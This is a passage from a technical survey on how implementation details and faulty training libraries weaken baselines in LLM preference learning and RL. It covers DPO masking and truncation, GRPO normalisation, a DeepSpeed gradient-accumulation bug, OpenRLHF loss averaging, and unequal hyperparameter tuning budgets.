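Preference losses should count only the response tokens, so the code normally masks the prompt, leaving its tokens out of the total. Whether a masking mistake matters depends on whether the loss sums or averages over tokens. Both responses share the same prompt, and a language model computes each token's probability only from the text before it, so with sums the prompt adds the same amount to both sides and cancels. In the example above, including a 300-token prompt with a log-ratio of +6 would give 16 − (−2), which is still 18.

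The prompt's contribution no longer cancels when the loss uses averages. The preferred side becomes 16/500 and the rejected side −2/400, so the gap falls from 0.13 to 0.037. A masking error can therefore have no effect in DPO code for months, then weaken the first length-normalised method that someone adds to that code.

A reimplementation can also differ in whether it applies a chat template, which adds markers to separate the user's turn from the assistant's. TRL adds these markers automatically if the dataset stores its examples as conversations, but it trains on plain strings as they are. The same preference pairs can therefore lead to different training runs, and a model trained without the markers may do worse if the evaluation adds them.

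A model has to learn to produce an end-of-text token in order to stop. Many programs also use this token as padding to fill out the shorter examples in a batch, and padding is ignored in the loss. If the code does this by masking every end-of-text token, it also masks the real ending, and the model often keeps writing after it should have stopped. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) warn against this in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They used a separate padding token, and their final models learned to end their summaries.

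When a tokenizer has no padding token, TRL uses the end-of-text token instead. This is harmless if the code identifies padding by position. But a reimplemented baseline could combine this fallback with custom masking code that identifies padding by token, which would also mask the real end-of-text tokens. The model may then not learn when to stop, and its rambling answers would look like a weakness of the method.

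Truncation can remove the ending too. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence, including the prompt. Suppose the prompt has 900 tokens and the preferred and rejected responses have 200 and 100, as before. The preferred response loses its last 76 tokens and its end-of-text token, while the rejected response is kept in full. The end-of-text token then appears only in the response that the loss makes less likely, so this pair trains the model not to stop. If the prompt alone exceeds 1,024 tokens, truncation removes both responses and the pair carries no information.

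If truncation kept the end of each sequence instead, the sequence with the longer response would lose the first 76 tokens of its prompt and the other would lose none, so the loss would compare answers to two slightly different prompts. Hugging Face has deprecated this option in TRL. Anyone who reruns an old recipe that relied on it will train on different text even if every other setting is the same.

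Huang and colleagues found that when a prompt exceeded 512 tokens, OpenAI's code for summarising Reddit posts dropped the post's last paragraph and left the remaining sentences complete. This shortened one example from 519 tokens to 449. A reimplementer who knew only the 512-token limit would have cut seven tokens, probably from the end of the prompt, which contains the cue to start summarising.

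### Dropout and the reference model

Dropout, a common guard against overfitting, randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so a model's log-probabilities change from one pass to the next. Preference losses compare the log-probabilities of two models, so this noise directly affects the quantity they train on. At the first step of DPO, the model and its reference model are usually identical, and the gap between their log-probabilities should be exactly zero, but dropout makes it nonzero.

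Dropout causes an additional problem in PPO, which limits each update by the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. This ratio should be 1 before the model has changed, but dropout moves it away from 1. Huang and colleagues switched dropout off for this reason and because it makes the penalty for drift unreliable. TRL now switches it off by default in both the trained model and the reference model. A team that writes its own DPO loop around a model with dropout has to do this itself.

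The reference model can also differ between implementations. By default, TRL uses the model as it was before preference training, which in the standard recipe is the SFT model. If someone starts from the SFT model but passes the base model as the reference, the gap between the trained model and the reference already includes whatever SFT changed. The loss then pushes less on pairs where SFT had already shifted probability toward the preferred response, and more on pairs where SFT had shifted it the other way.

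Such a mismatch can arise by accident when developers freeze the original weights and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. Some code obtains the reference model by switching the adapter off, which saves memory. This works if the frozen weights are those of the SFT model, but if SFT produced the adapter, switching it off restores the base model instead. *DPO important fixes* also lists a change that made TRL stop with an error when a user supplied both a reference model and a new adapter configuration, because the two instructions conflict.

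TRL can also update the reference model during training. With this option on, TRL replaces the reference model every 512 steps with a mixture of 60% current model and 40% old reference model. The option comes from a separate method, TR-DPO, and weakens the pull towards the starting model. A run that used it would still apply the DPO formula at every step.

The effect of such choices is hard to isolate after the fact. In *TRL/Original DPO*, an informal log of 38 runs posted on Weights & Biases by a user, the original DPO code did better than TRL's by a margin the user calls "quite large". But the original code trained all weights in 32-bit precision and kept two full models in memory, while the TRL runs trained an adapter in 16-bit precision. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The log is not evidence that TRL's loss was wrong, though a reader might take it that way.

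### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarisation pipeline

PPO-based RLHF involves many more decisions than DPO. Huang and colleagues listed 25 of them while rebuilding OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, an early demonstration of RLHF for language models. They chose summarisation because the outputs are short and bad summaries are fairly easy to recognise. This made it practical to retrain and correct the pipeline repeatedly.

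Huang and colleagues used three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, with four random seeds for each size. OpenAI had tuned its learning rates separately for SFT, the reward model and PPO, but Huang and colleagues used $3\times10^{-6}$ for all three without tuning. They otherwise followed OpenAI's setup closely.

The reimplementation matched OpenAI's pattern of results across model sizes. Larger models imitated the reference summaries better after SFT. The reward models agreed with human choices in 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of cases at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After PPO, larger models also won more often against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-3.5, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of the time.

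The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. This is weaker evidence of a faithful rebuild, because the new models were larger and had different pretraining. The 1-billion-parameter models would be a closer match in size, but two of the four PPO runs at that size went wrong. They reached a higher training objective than the other runs by drifting very far from the SFT model, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. One of these models wrote long strings of words without spaces. All four runs used the same code, so a single run cannot show whether a rebuilt baseline has a bug or works reliably.

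Several details were missing from OpenAI's paper, and Huang and colleagues recovered them from the old code or from the behaviour of the released model. Because the released model's summaries always stayed under 48 tokens and ended properly, they inferred that the training code generated a fixed number of tokens, cut the text at the first end-of-text token and gave any summary without one a low fixed score of −1, whatever its content. They also had to guess how OpenAI trained on a million prompts from a dataset of 116,722, and decided to reshuffle and reuse the dataset about eight and a half times.

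The end-of-text token also marks where to read the reward. The reward model outputs a number at every token, but its training uses only the one at the end of the response, so the others are meaningless. In one example, the output was 0.65 at the end-of-text token and −3.93 three tokens earlier. Code that reads the score from the wrong position will still return plausible numbers, and PPO will train on them.

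The paper and the code also seemed to differ on the starting weights of the reward model's last layer. Both draw them from a normal distribution centred on zero, but the paper gives the second parameter as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the width of the model, and the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. Huang and colleagues call the paper's formula a typo. It could equally be a difference in notation, since a variance of $1/(d+1)$ equals a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. A reimplementer who read the paper's value as a standard deviation would start with weights about 45 times too small in a model of width 2,048.

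Huang and colleagues justify most of the 25 details by reasoning or by fidelity to the original, without showing how much each one matters. They ran a full comparison for only one, reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Whitening led to shorter summaries and a lower win rate. Among summaries of similar length, models with and without it did about equally well, so most of the drop in win rate came from length. They also found that padding prompts on the left instead of the right changed the reward by a negligible amount, about 0.0005 on average.

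Their list is therefore most useful for showing where to look. It dates from a time when open PPO code was scarce, and it needs changes for newer algorithms. GRPO, for example, has no value network to initialise, but it raises its own questions about averaging.

### GRPO's two divisions

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses and scores them. Leaving aside clipping and the penalty for drift, each update increases

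$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}), \qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage $A_i$ makes the tokens of a response more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objected to two parts of this formula, the division by the length $|y_i|$ and the division by $s$, and proposed a variant without them called Dr. GRPO.

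If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, dividing by length discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as much. Training therefore favours longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the correct ones. The 2025 paper raised the concern that this makes wrong answers grow longer during training, and that observers could mistake the growth for deeper reasoning.

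DAPO, the recipe of Yu and colleagues, took a third route. It averages over all tokens in the group but keeps the division by $s$. For a group that consists of one 100-token and one 1,000-token response, the three rules give these weights:

| Rule | Weight per token, short response | Weight per token, long response | Long response's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO: average within each response, then across responses | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 50% |
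| DAPO: average over all tokens | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 91% |
| Dr. GRPO: divide by a fixed number, here 4,000 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 91% |

The argument for removing the length division is that the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gradient of the expected reward also contains a sum. The same reasoning favoured sums in DPO. However, if every token has the same weight, a single very long response can dominate an update. Giving each response equal weight is a reasonable way to prevent this.

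Dividing by $s$ changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with eight answers per prompt. The division doubles every advantage in the group if four answers are correct and triples them if only one is, so very hard and very easy prompts gain weight relative to those in the middle. But the division also puts prompts on a common scale when a reward model gives much larger scores to some than to others.

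Implementations of the standard deviation divide the sum of squared deviations by either $G$ or $G-1$. Using $G-1$ makes all advantages 6% smaller for groups of eight and 29% smaller for groups of two. Huang and colleagues specified the first version in their whitening code because PyTorch defaults to the second.

TRL's loss option named after Dr. GRPO removes only the division by length. Division by the standard deviation has its own setting and is on by default, so a user who changes only the loss option gets only one of Dr. GRPO's two changes. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists TRL configurations intended to match published papers and gives sources for some of the values. For GSPO, a variant that compares old and new probabilities for whole responses, the clipping threshold comes from the second version of the paper. The choice to set the drift penalty to zero comes from a comment on a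 code change in verl, a different library. Someone who worked only from the first version of the paper could have missed both.

### A two-armed bandit in which GRPO picks the worse arm

Dividing by the standard deviation can do more than reweight prompts. An example is a bandit problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions and receives a reward. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 2 and it is the better choice.

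REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, makes actions more likely in proportion to their reward, usually after subtracting an average. Suppose both algorithms sample groups of two and subtract the group's mean. A group with the same arm twice has no net effect, because its two advantages cancel. In a group with one pull of each arm, the outcomes are:

| Risky arm pays | Probability | REINFORCE: advantage of the safe arm | GRPO: advantage of the safe arm |
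|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | −4.5 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.5 | +0.6 |

REINFORCE moves towards the risky arm and GRPO towards the safe one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which with two responses preserves only which reward was higher. It therefore learns to choose the arm that wins more often, even when that arm earns less on average.

The reversal can occur only when rewards take more than two values, as reward model scores do. If both arms give rewards of either 0 or 1, the arm that wins more comparisons also has the higher average reward, and both algorithms move towards it. A reimplementer who tests GRPO only on maths problems marked right or wrong would not notice this difference.

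The direction of GRPO's updates also depends on group size. With eight pulls, four of each arm, GRPO still moves towards the safe arm on average. In very large groups, the standard deviation hardly changes from one group to the next, so dividing by it only rescales the updates, and GRPO moves towards the risky arm, as REINFORCE does. Two GRPO baselines with identical loss code can therefore learn opposite preferences if one uses groups of eight and the other groups of a thousand.

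## Faults in shared training libraries that weaken baselines

Even when the loss formula is correct, a fault in the training library can weaken a baseline, because the library computes the gradients, adds them up and updates the weights. The best-documented case comes from training models to reason about mathematics, not from preference learning. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced the apparent success of several new methods largely to faults in the software used to train their baselines. The faults were in DeepSpeed, which spreads training over many GPUs, and OpenRLHF, which builds on it. Preference-learning papers use both. TRL can run on DeepSpeed, and OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* covers SFT, reward models and DPO.

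### The methods and the baseline they had to beat

The standard recipe for a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards correct final answers. RL alone makes little progress on hard problems, because the model gets no reward if it never finds a correct answer. Mixed-policy methods therefore combine expert solutions and RL in a single stage. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which adds a stronger model's solutions to the responses that GRPO samples. ReLIFT alternates between SFT and RL, while SRFT optimises both losses in every batch. Prefix-RFT has the model continue from the opening of an expert solution, and HPT switches to SFT when all the model's attempts fail.

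All five papers describe training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of about 46,000 problems, with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Each reports that its method beat SFT alone and SFT followed by RL.

### How DeepSpeed dropped most of each batch

A training batch often does not fit into GPU memory, so the library splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each and updates the weights once, using the sum. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes an example with four micro-batches, where the stored gradient should grow from $G_1$ to $G_1+G_2+G_3+G_4$ before the update. The update then matches one on the full batch.

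DeepSpeed can also save GPU memory by moving the optimiser, the part that turns gradients into weight changes, to the CPU. The gradients then have to travel from the GPU to the CPU. With this option on, the faulty code worked as follows:

1. The GPU computed the gradient of the first micro-batch, and the code copied it to the CPU.
2. The GPU computed the remaining gradients and added them up correctly, but the code did not copy the result.
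3. The optimiser updated the weights from the first micro-batch's gradient alone.

The copy command was in a conditional branch that ran only when the micro-batch counter was zero. Limozin and colleagues moved it out of that branch.

Suppose a team uses batches of 64 examples on eight GPUs, and each GPU handles one example at a time. Each update then takes eight micro-batches of eight examples, but the faulty optimiser uses only the first micro-batch. If the team goes through the data three times, reshuffling before each pass, only about a third of the examples influence the weights.

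Such a run doesn't crash, and the model still learns. The gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) is too small and the average loss is incorrect, but these errors are hard to notice without a correct run for comparison. Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels a constant change in gradient size, so the harm probably comes from the missing examples, which make each update noisier than the learning rate was chosen for.

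The fault entered DeepSpeed in September 2024, in a change meant to fix an earlier one. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, the older code started its counter at the wrong value and copied gradients at the wrong steps, so runs from before that date may have a different error in the same place. A user pointed out the new mistake in a comment on the change, as DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm* acknowledges, but it stayed in the code for about a year and a half, until Limozin, working on a master's thesis, submitted the correction.

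DeepSpeed released the correction in version 0.19.0, together with repairs to two similar faults. One fault discarded all but the last gradient when a program computed several gradients per update with the accumulation setting at 1. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* reports a test on a three-layer network. Before the repair, the weights differed from those of a run without offloading by up to 0.002, twice the learning rate, and afterwards only by rounding error. The other fault left the last micro-batch out of the average across GPUs in one of DeepSpeed's 16-bit optimisers.

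### How OpenRLHF averaged the loss

The standard SFT loss is an average over all response tokens in a batch. OpenRLHF instead averaged within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. Take one mini-batch with 100 response tokens and a mean loss of 1.0, and another with 900 tokens and a mean loss of 2.0:

$$\text{mean of means} = \frac{1.0+2.0}{2} = 1.5, \qquad \text{mean per token} = \frac{100\times1.0+900\times2.0}{1000} = 1.9$$

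The gap between 1.5 and 1.9 affects training as well as the logged number, because the gradient has the same weighting. A token in the short mini-batch therefore counts nine times as much as one in the long mini-batch. The same thing happens when each GPU averages over its own examples before the library combines the results.

Limozin and colleagues explain that SFT code inherited this shortcut from pretraining, where developers pack text so that every GPU gets the same number of tokens, which makes the mean of means correct. SFT examples vary in length, so the weighting is wrong at almost every step.

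GRPO's division by length also gives each token in a short response extra weight, but this is by design. In OpenRLHF, a token's weight depended on which other examples were on the same GPU, so the same data and settings could produce different objectives on different hardware.

Developers knew about this kind of fault. Hugging Face announced a fix for its trainer in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* in October 2024, and verl's developers fixed the fault in their newer RL library in November 2025. OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, another popular training library, still had it when Limozin and colleagues wrote their paper in 2026. Limozin and colleagues submitted a correction to OpenRLHF.

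### What the corrections did to the SFT score

Limozin and colleagues ran SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in OpenRLHF with neither correction, with each one alone and with both. They also ran the same SFT in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed. The table gives percentage scores on two mathematics benchmarks and one general benchmark, and the average over all six benchmarks tested. Each figure is a mean over three seeds, and the last column includes the standard deviation.

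| SFT run | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 25.8 | 85.9 | 43.8 | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging corrected | 28.7 | 85.5 | 44.0 | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimiser corrected | 35.1 | 88.6 | 49.4 | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both corrected | 34.9 | 89.7 | 49.8 | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | 33.6 | 90.0 | 50.2 | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

Correcting the optimiser alone raises the average by 5.1 points, far more than the spread between seeds. Correcting the averaging fault adds only 0.8 points on its own and 0.6 on top of the optimiser correction, and with three seeds either gain could be mostly chance. This correction did make the training loss visibly steadier. The corrected OpenRLHF matches verl in score, loss and gradient norm, which is strong evidence that no other large fault remains in this SFT setup.

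### The ranking with a corrected baseline

Limozin and colleagues then used verl to train a full baseline of SFT followed by 500 steps of GRPO. They reran LUFFY and ReLIFT and copied the published scores of the other three methods. The mathematics averages cover six benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama-3.1-8B. The average for other subjects covers three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Method | Origin of the Qwen score | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama, mathematics |
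|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | own runs, three seeds | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | own runs, three seeds | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | rerun, one seed | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| LUFFY | reported | 50.1 | 57.8 | – |
| ReLIFT | rerun, one seed | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | reported | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | reported | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | reported | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

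On mathematics, SFT followed by RL beats the best competing method by 3.8 points with Qwen and 22.2 points with Llama. SFT alone beats LUFFY and Prefix-RFT on the Qwen average but scores slightly below SRFT and HPT.

LUFFY's rerun is 3.8 points below its reported score, and ReLIFT's is below the reported score on all five mathematics benchmarks that have one. Limozin and colleagues may have made the common mistake of running a rival method badly, or their evaluation may be stricter than the original ones. Neither would inflate the new baseline's 3.8-point lead over SRFT, because that lead is measured against SRFT's reported score and a stricter evaluation would have lowered the new baseline's score too.

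The Qwen score of 57.0 comes from a run with the same number of RL steps as its rivals but more computation. Limozin and colleagues give no total for this 500-step run, but by the formula they use for a shorter version, it comes to about $1.4\times10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, roughly twice LUFFY's figure. They estimate that the short version, with only 50 RL steps at a higher learning rate, takes $3.63\times10^{19}$ operations, compared with $6.65\times10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.76\times10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. The short version is better evidence that the older recipe is efficient, because it still scores 55.6 on mathematics, 2.4 points above SRFT.

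The Llama gap is harder to attribute to the faults, because Limozin and colleagues report no faulty SFT run for that model. They suggest that Llama was pretrained on little mathematics and needs SFT before it produces anything RL can reward. After SFT, RL started at about 60% of the maximum reward, while LUFFY and ReLIFT never passed 30%. The prompts also differed. Earlier papers used a simplified prompt for Llama on the grounds that it couldn't follow the full one, and the three copied Llama scores come from that prompt. Limozin and colleagues used the full prompt because Llama could follow it after a correct SFT stage.

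### Why the fault hit only one side

All five mixed-policy methods were trained in verl, which the DeepSpeed fault did not affect, but their SFT baselines were often trained in other libraries. Yan and colleagues trained LUFFY's baseline in OpenRLHF with the optimiser on the CPU, the faulty configuration. Because the fault lowered only the baseline's score, the whole loss was added to LUFFY's apparent improvement, whereas much of it would have cancelled out if both scores had fallen by similar amounts.

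LUFFY's published scores on the six benchmarks from the OpenRLHF test average about 52.7. This is 4 points above the SFT run with both faults and 1 point below the corrected run, so correcting the faults is enough to put SFT ahead of LUFFY.

Researchers commonly build a new RL method in a recent RL library and train the SFT baseline with whatever tool they already have, because SFT seems too simple to go wrong. RL libraries can have faults too. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists an issue in verl in which the model's sampled responses came back as empty strings and training continued. But a team will probably look for the cause if its new method fails, whereas it has no reason to investigate a mediocre SFT score.

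The Prefix-RFT paper copied its SFT baseline score from the LUFFY paper, so it repeated the faulty score without running the faulty code. Limozin and colleagues assume that the ReLIFT and HPT baselines had the same problem, though the evidence for these is weaker. ReLIFT's team used Llama-Factory but has not released its settings, and the HPT paper gives no details of its SFT stage.

SRFT's SFT baseline was weak for a different reason. It used a learning rate ten times lower than LUFFY's and twice the batch size. When Limozin and colleagues ran those settings in verl, SFT averaged 48.3 on the same six benchmarks, compared with 53.8 under LUFFY's settings. SRFT itself scores 55.9, so its lead over SFT shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1 when SFT uses LUFFY's settings. The OpenRLHF run with both faults also happened to score 48.3, so a low baseline score doesn't show whether the code or the settings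 caused it.

### How far the result reaches

SFT followed by RL averages 59.9 on subjects other than mathematics, behind SRFT's 62.5 and slightly ahead of ReLIFT's reported 59.5. SFT alone does badly on these subjects. It scores 24.6 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, which is no better than guessing. RL then raises this to 40.6. The corrected baseline undermines the claim that mixed-policy methods are better at mathematics, but SRFT may still be better at preserving general abilities.

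Limozin and colleagues trained only on mathematics and only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also did not try a mixed-policy method on top of a correctly trained SFT model. This combination is also missing from the criticised papers, because they present their methods as replacements for the two-stage recipe. It might score higher than either approach alone.

The criticised authors do not appear to have published a reply. Later results are mixed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) computes an SFT update and an RL update in parallel from the same weights and averages them. This beat the standard pipeline when the model had 32 attempts at each problem, but with a single attempt it did worse than SFT or RL alone. Limozin and colleagues measured single-attempt accuracy, so the two results are compatible. In a medical pilot study in *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), SFT followed by RL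 reached the reward obtainable by imitation and then stopped improving. The paper promotes a rival method, though it also reports that ordinary mixed-policy training fails.

### Whether DPO results suffered too

The optimiser fault does not depend on the loss, so a DPO run would lose gradients in the same way as an SFT run. The fault would affect a DPO run only if the run used a DeepSpeed version between the September 2024 change and 0.19.0, one of DeepSpeed's first two memory-saving levels (ZeRO-1 or ZeRO-2), an optimiser on the CPU, and more than one micro-batch per update. The last two conditions are plausible for DPO, which usually keeps a reference model in memory alongside the trained one. Hugging Face recommends gradient accumulation for DPO when memory is short and gives an example with eight steps.

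*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), for example, uses eight GPUs with one preference pair each and 16 accumulation steps, for a batch of 128 pairs. Under the fault, each update would use only eight of those pairs. There is no sign that this study moved its optimiser to the CPU, so the fault gives no reason to doubt its results.

The fault does not affect some other DPO studies. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) moved the optimiser to the CPU for its larger models but used ZeRO-3, which has separate code. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, used PyTorch's own distributed training system instead of DeepSpeed.

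Nobody seems to have directly tested how the fault affects DPO. It may have made some published DPO scores too low, but that is an inference from how the code works, and the size of any effect is unknown.

The averaging fault should not affect the standard DPO loss. DPO computes one loss per pair, so mini-batches with equal numbers of pairs should have equal weight regardless of response length. But the fault can still distort the SFT stage before DPO, and therefore the reference model. It can also directly affect RL losses that average over all tokens, as in DAPO.

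If a team trains DPO and the competing methods from one SFT checkpoint in one library, either fault affects every method, so the ranking may still be correct even though the scores are too low. A wrong ranking is more likely when the methods are trained in different libraries, such as PPO in verl and DPO in TRL.

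## Unequal hyperparameter tuning

Even when the code is correct, a baseline can lose because its authors or their rivals tried too few hyperparameter settings for it. For example, poor settings weakened the SFT baseline for SRFT. A method's tuning budget is the number of settings a team tries before reporting the best score, and new methods usually get a bigger budget than their baselines.

Authors rarely neglect a baseline on purpose. They tune their own method while developing it, because each time they test a new version of the loss, they also learn which learning rates and values of β work. They have little reason to keep tuning a baseline that trails their method, or to look for bugs in it.

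### What the best of several settings is worth

Suppose two methods are equally good, and that the score of each varies across reasonable settings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points around a mean $\mu$. If each setting is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the expected best score after $n$ settings is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + 1.5\,e_n$$

where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, about 0.85 for three draws and 1.87 for twenty.

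| Settings tried | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain over a single setting, in points | 0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

On average, the best of 20 settings beats a single setting by 2.8 points and beats the best of 3 by 1.5. Many papers would report either gap as an improvement. A method with 20 settings finishes ahead of an equally good method with 3 settings 87% of the time (20/23), because each of the 23 scores is equally likely to be the highest. This figure doesn't depend on the scores being normally distributed.

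The gains from trying more hyperparameter settings shrink quickly. Going from 15 settings to 30 adds less than half a point, so unequal tuning budgets distort a comparison most when the baseline gets only a few runs.

Real scores violate both assumptions. They have a ceiling, which limits the gain from long searches, and a tail of failed runs, which makes trying only one setting riskier. Neighbouring settings on a grid also give similar scores, so trying 20 of them helps less than 20 independent draws would. If the scores of every pair of settings have a correlation of 0.5, the gain of 2.8 points shrinks to 2.0. A baseline's single setting is usually a recommended value rather than a random draw, which shrinks the gain further.

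Some of the gain is also luck. If half the variance between settings comes from chance in training and evaluation, only about 1.4 of the 2.8 points would remain in a fresh run. A team can remove part of this luck by choosing settings on one group of benchmarks and reporting scores on another. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) put AlpacaEval 2 in the development group and did not look at scores on the unseen group while building their models, so that they could later check how far their choices of data, algorithms and hyperparameters had overfitted. This split does not correct for unequal tuning budgets, because a better-tuned method really is better on new benchmarks too.

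### The expected-best-score curve

A table of best scores doesn't show how many settings each method needed. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed plotting the expected best validation score against the number of settings tried. Suppose a team has tried $N$ randomly chosen settings, with scores sorted as $v_1 \le \dots \le v_N$. If someone draws $n$ of these at random, with repeats allowed, the expected best score is

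$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that $v_i$ is the highest score drawn. Plotting the curve requires no extra training, because it uses only runs the team already has.

Take a sensitive method with scores of 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 at five settings, and a robust one with scores of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22:

| Settings tried | Sensitive method | Robust method |
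|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 21.2 |
| 5 | 22.3 | 21.6 |

A table of best scores would put the sensitive method ahead, 24 to 22, but someone who can do only three runs should expect a higher score from the robust method. The curve depends on the range the team searched, and a badly chosen range lowers the whole curve. The formula also assumes random sampling, so it fits poorly when a researcher adjusts settings by hand after seeing each result.

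### Identical settings or equal budgets

A fair comparison can mean running every method with identical settings, or giving every method an equal tuning budget and letting each use its own best setting. Identical settings make sense for the dataset or the number of training examples, but much less sense for β, as search ranges from four papers show. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty to existing losses when the preferred response becomes too unlikely. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model once, then uses it as the reference model for a second DPO run from the original starting point. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loss with no hyperparameters, and *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adjusts SimPO's margin γ automatically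 for each pair.

| Source | Values of β listed for DPO | Values of β listed for SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.01, 0.1 | 2.5, 5, 10 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 2, 2.5 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 2, 2.5 |
| Liao and colleagues | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |

The ranges don't overlap in any row, and any shared β would severely weaken one of the methods. The best values that Pan and colleagues found were between 0.005 and 0.05 for DPO and always 2.5 for SimPO, which is 50 to 500 times larger. With β = 2.5, DPO's push on a pair falls to about 1% of its starting strength once the gap $h$ reaches 2, so the model hardly moves from the reference. With β = 0.05, SimPO pushes about equally hard on pairs in the right order and pairs in the wrong order.

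Even methods that share a loss can need different values of β. Pre-DPO uses the DPO formula and changes only the reference model, but for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B its best β was 0.2, against 0.005 for ordinary DPO. One likely reason is that β controls how strongly the reference model changes the weight of each pair. Suppose the reference model's log-probability gap between the two responses is 20 larger than the trained model's. The weight of that pair is then $\sigma(20\beta)$, which is 0.52 at β = 0.005 and 0.98 at β = 0.2. At the lower value, all pairs count almost equally, so a comparison at a shared β of 0.005 would have given Pre-DPO's reference model little effect.

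Equal tuning budgets are fairer, but the same number of runs gives a coarser search for a method with more hyperparameters. DPO has two main settings, β and the learning rate, and SimPO adds γ. With 12 runs, a team can try three values of β at four learning rates for DPO, but only, say, two values of β, two of γ and three learning rates for SimPO. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a user can achieve with 12 runs, since a SimPO user has to tune γ too. If the aim is to compare the two losses at their best, SimPO needs more runs.

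The position of the range matters as much as the number of runs. When the best value tried is at the edge of the range, a better one may lie outside it. In Pan and colleagues' results, DPO's best β was the lowest value tried in two of the four setups, and SimPO's was the highest value tried in all four. For Pre-DPO, their own method, the best β was always inside the range. Pan and colleagues took the ranges from earlier work, so this was probably not deliberate, but the ranges suited Pre-DPO better than DPO or SimPO.

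Learning-rate ranges show the same problem. Chen and colleagues searched from $1\times10^{-6}$ to $8\times10^{-6}$, while Pan and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues searched from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $1\times10^{-6}$. All three teams trained for one epoch with batches of 128, yet the two ranges share only $1\times10^{-6}$. Three of the four best DPO learning rates that Pan and colleagues report are below the lowest rate that Chen and colleagues tried. Both ranges may have been suitable because the models differed, but readers can learn little from a claim of "comprehensive" tuning unless the paper reports the range.

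### Evidence that tuning changes rankings

Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier research may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported baselines below their potential. They say DPO, IPO and SimPO are extremely sensitive to the learning rate. Their suggestion is plausible, but they did not rerun the earlier baselines with better tuning to measure the difference.

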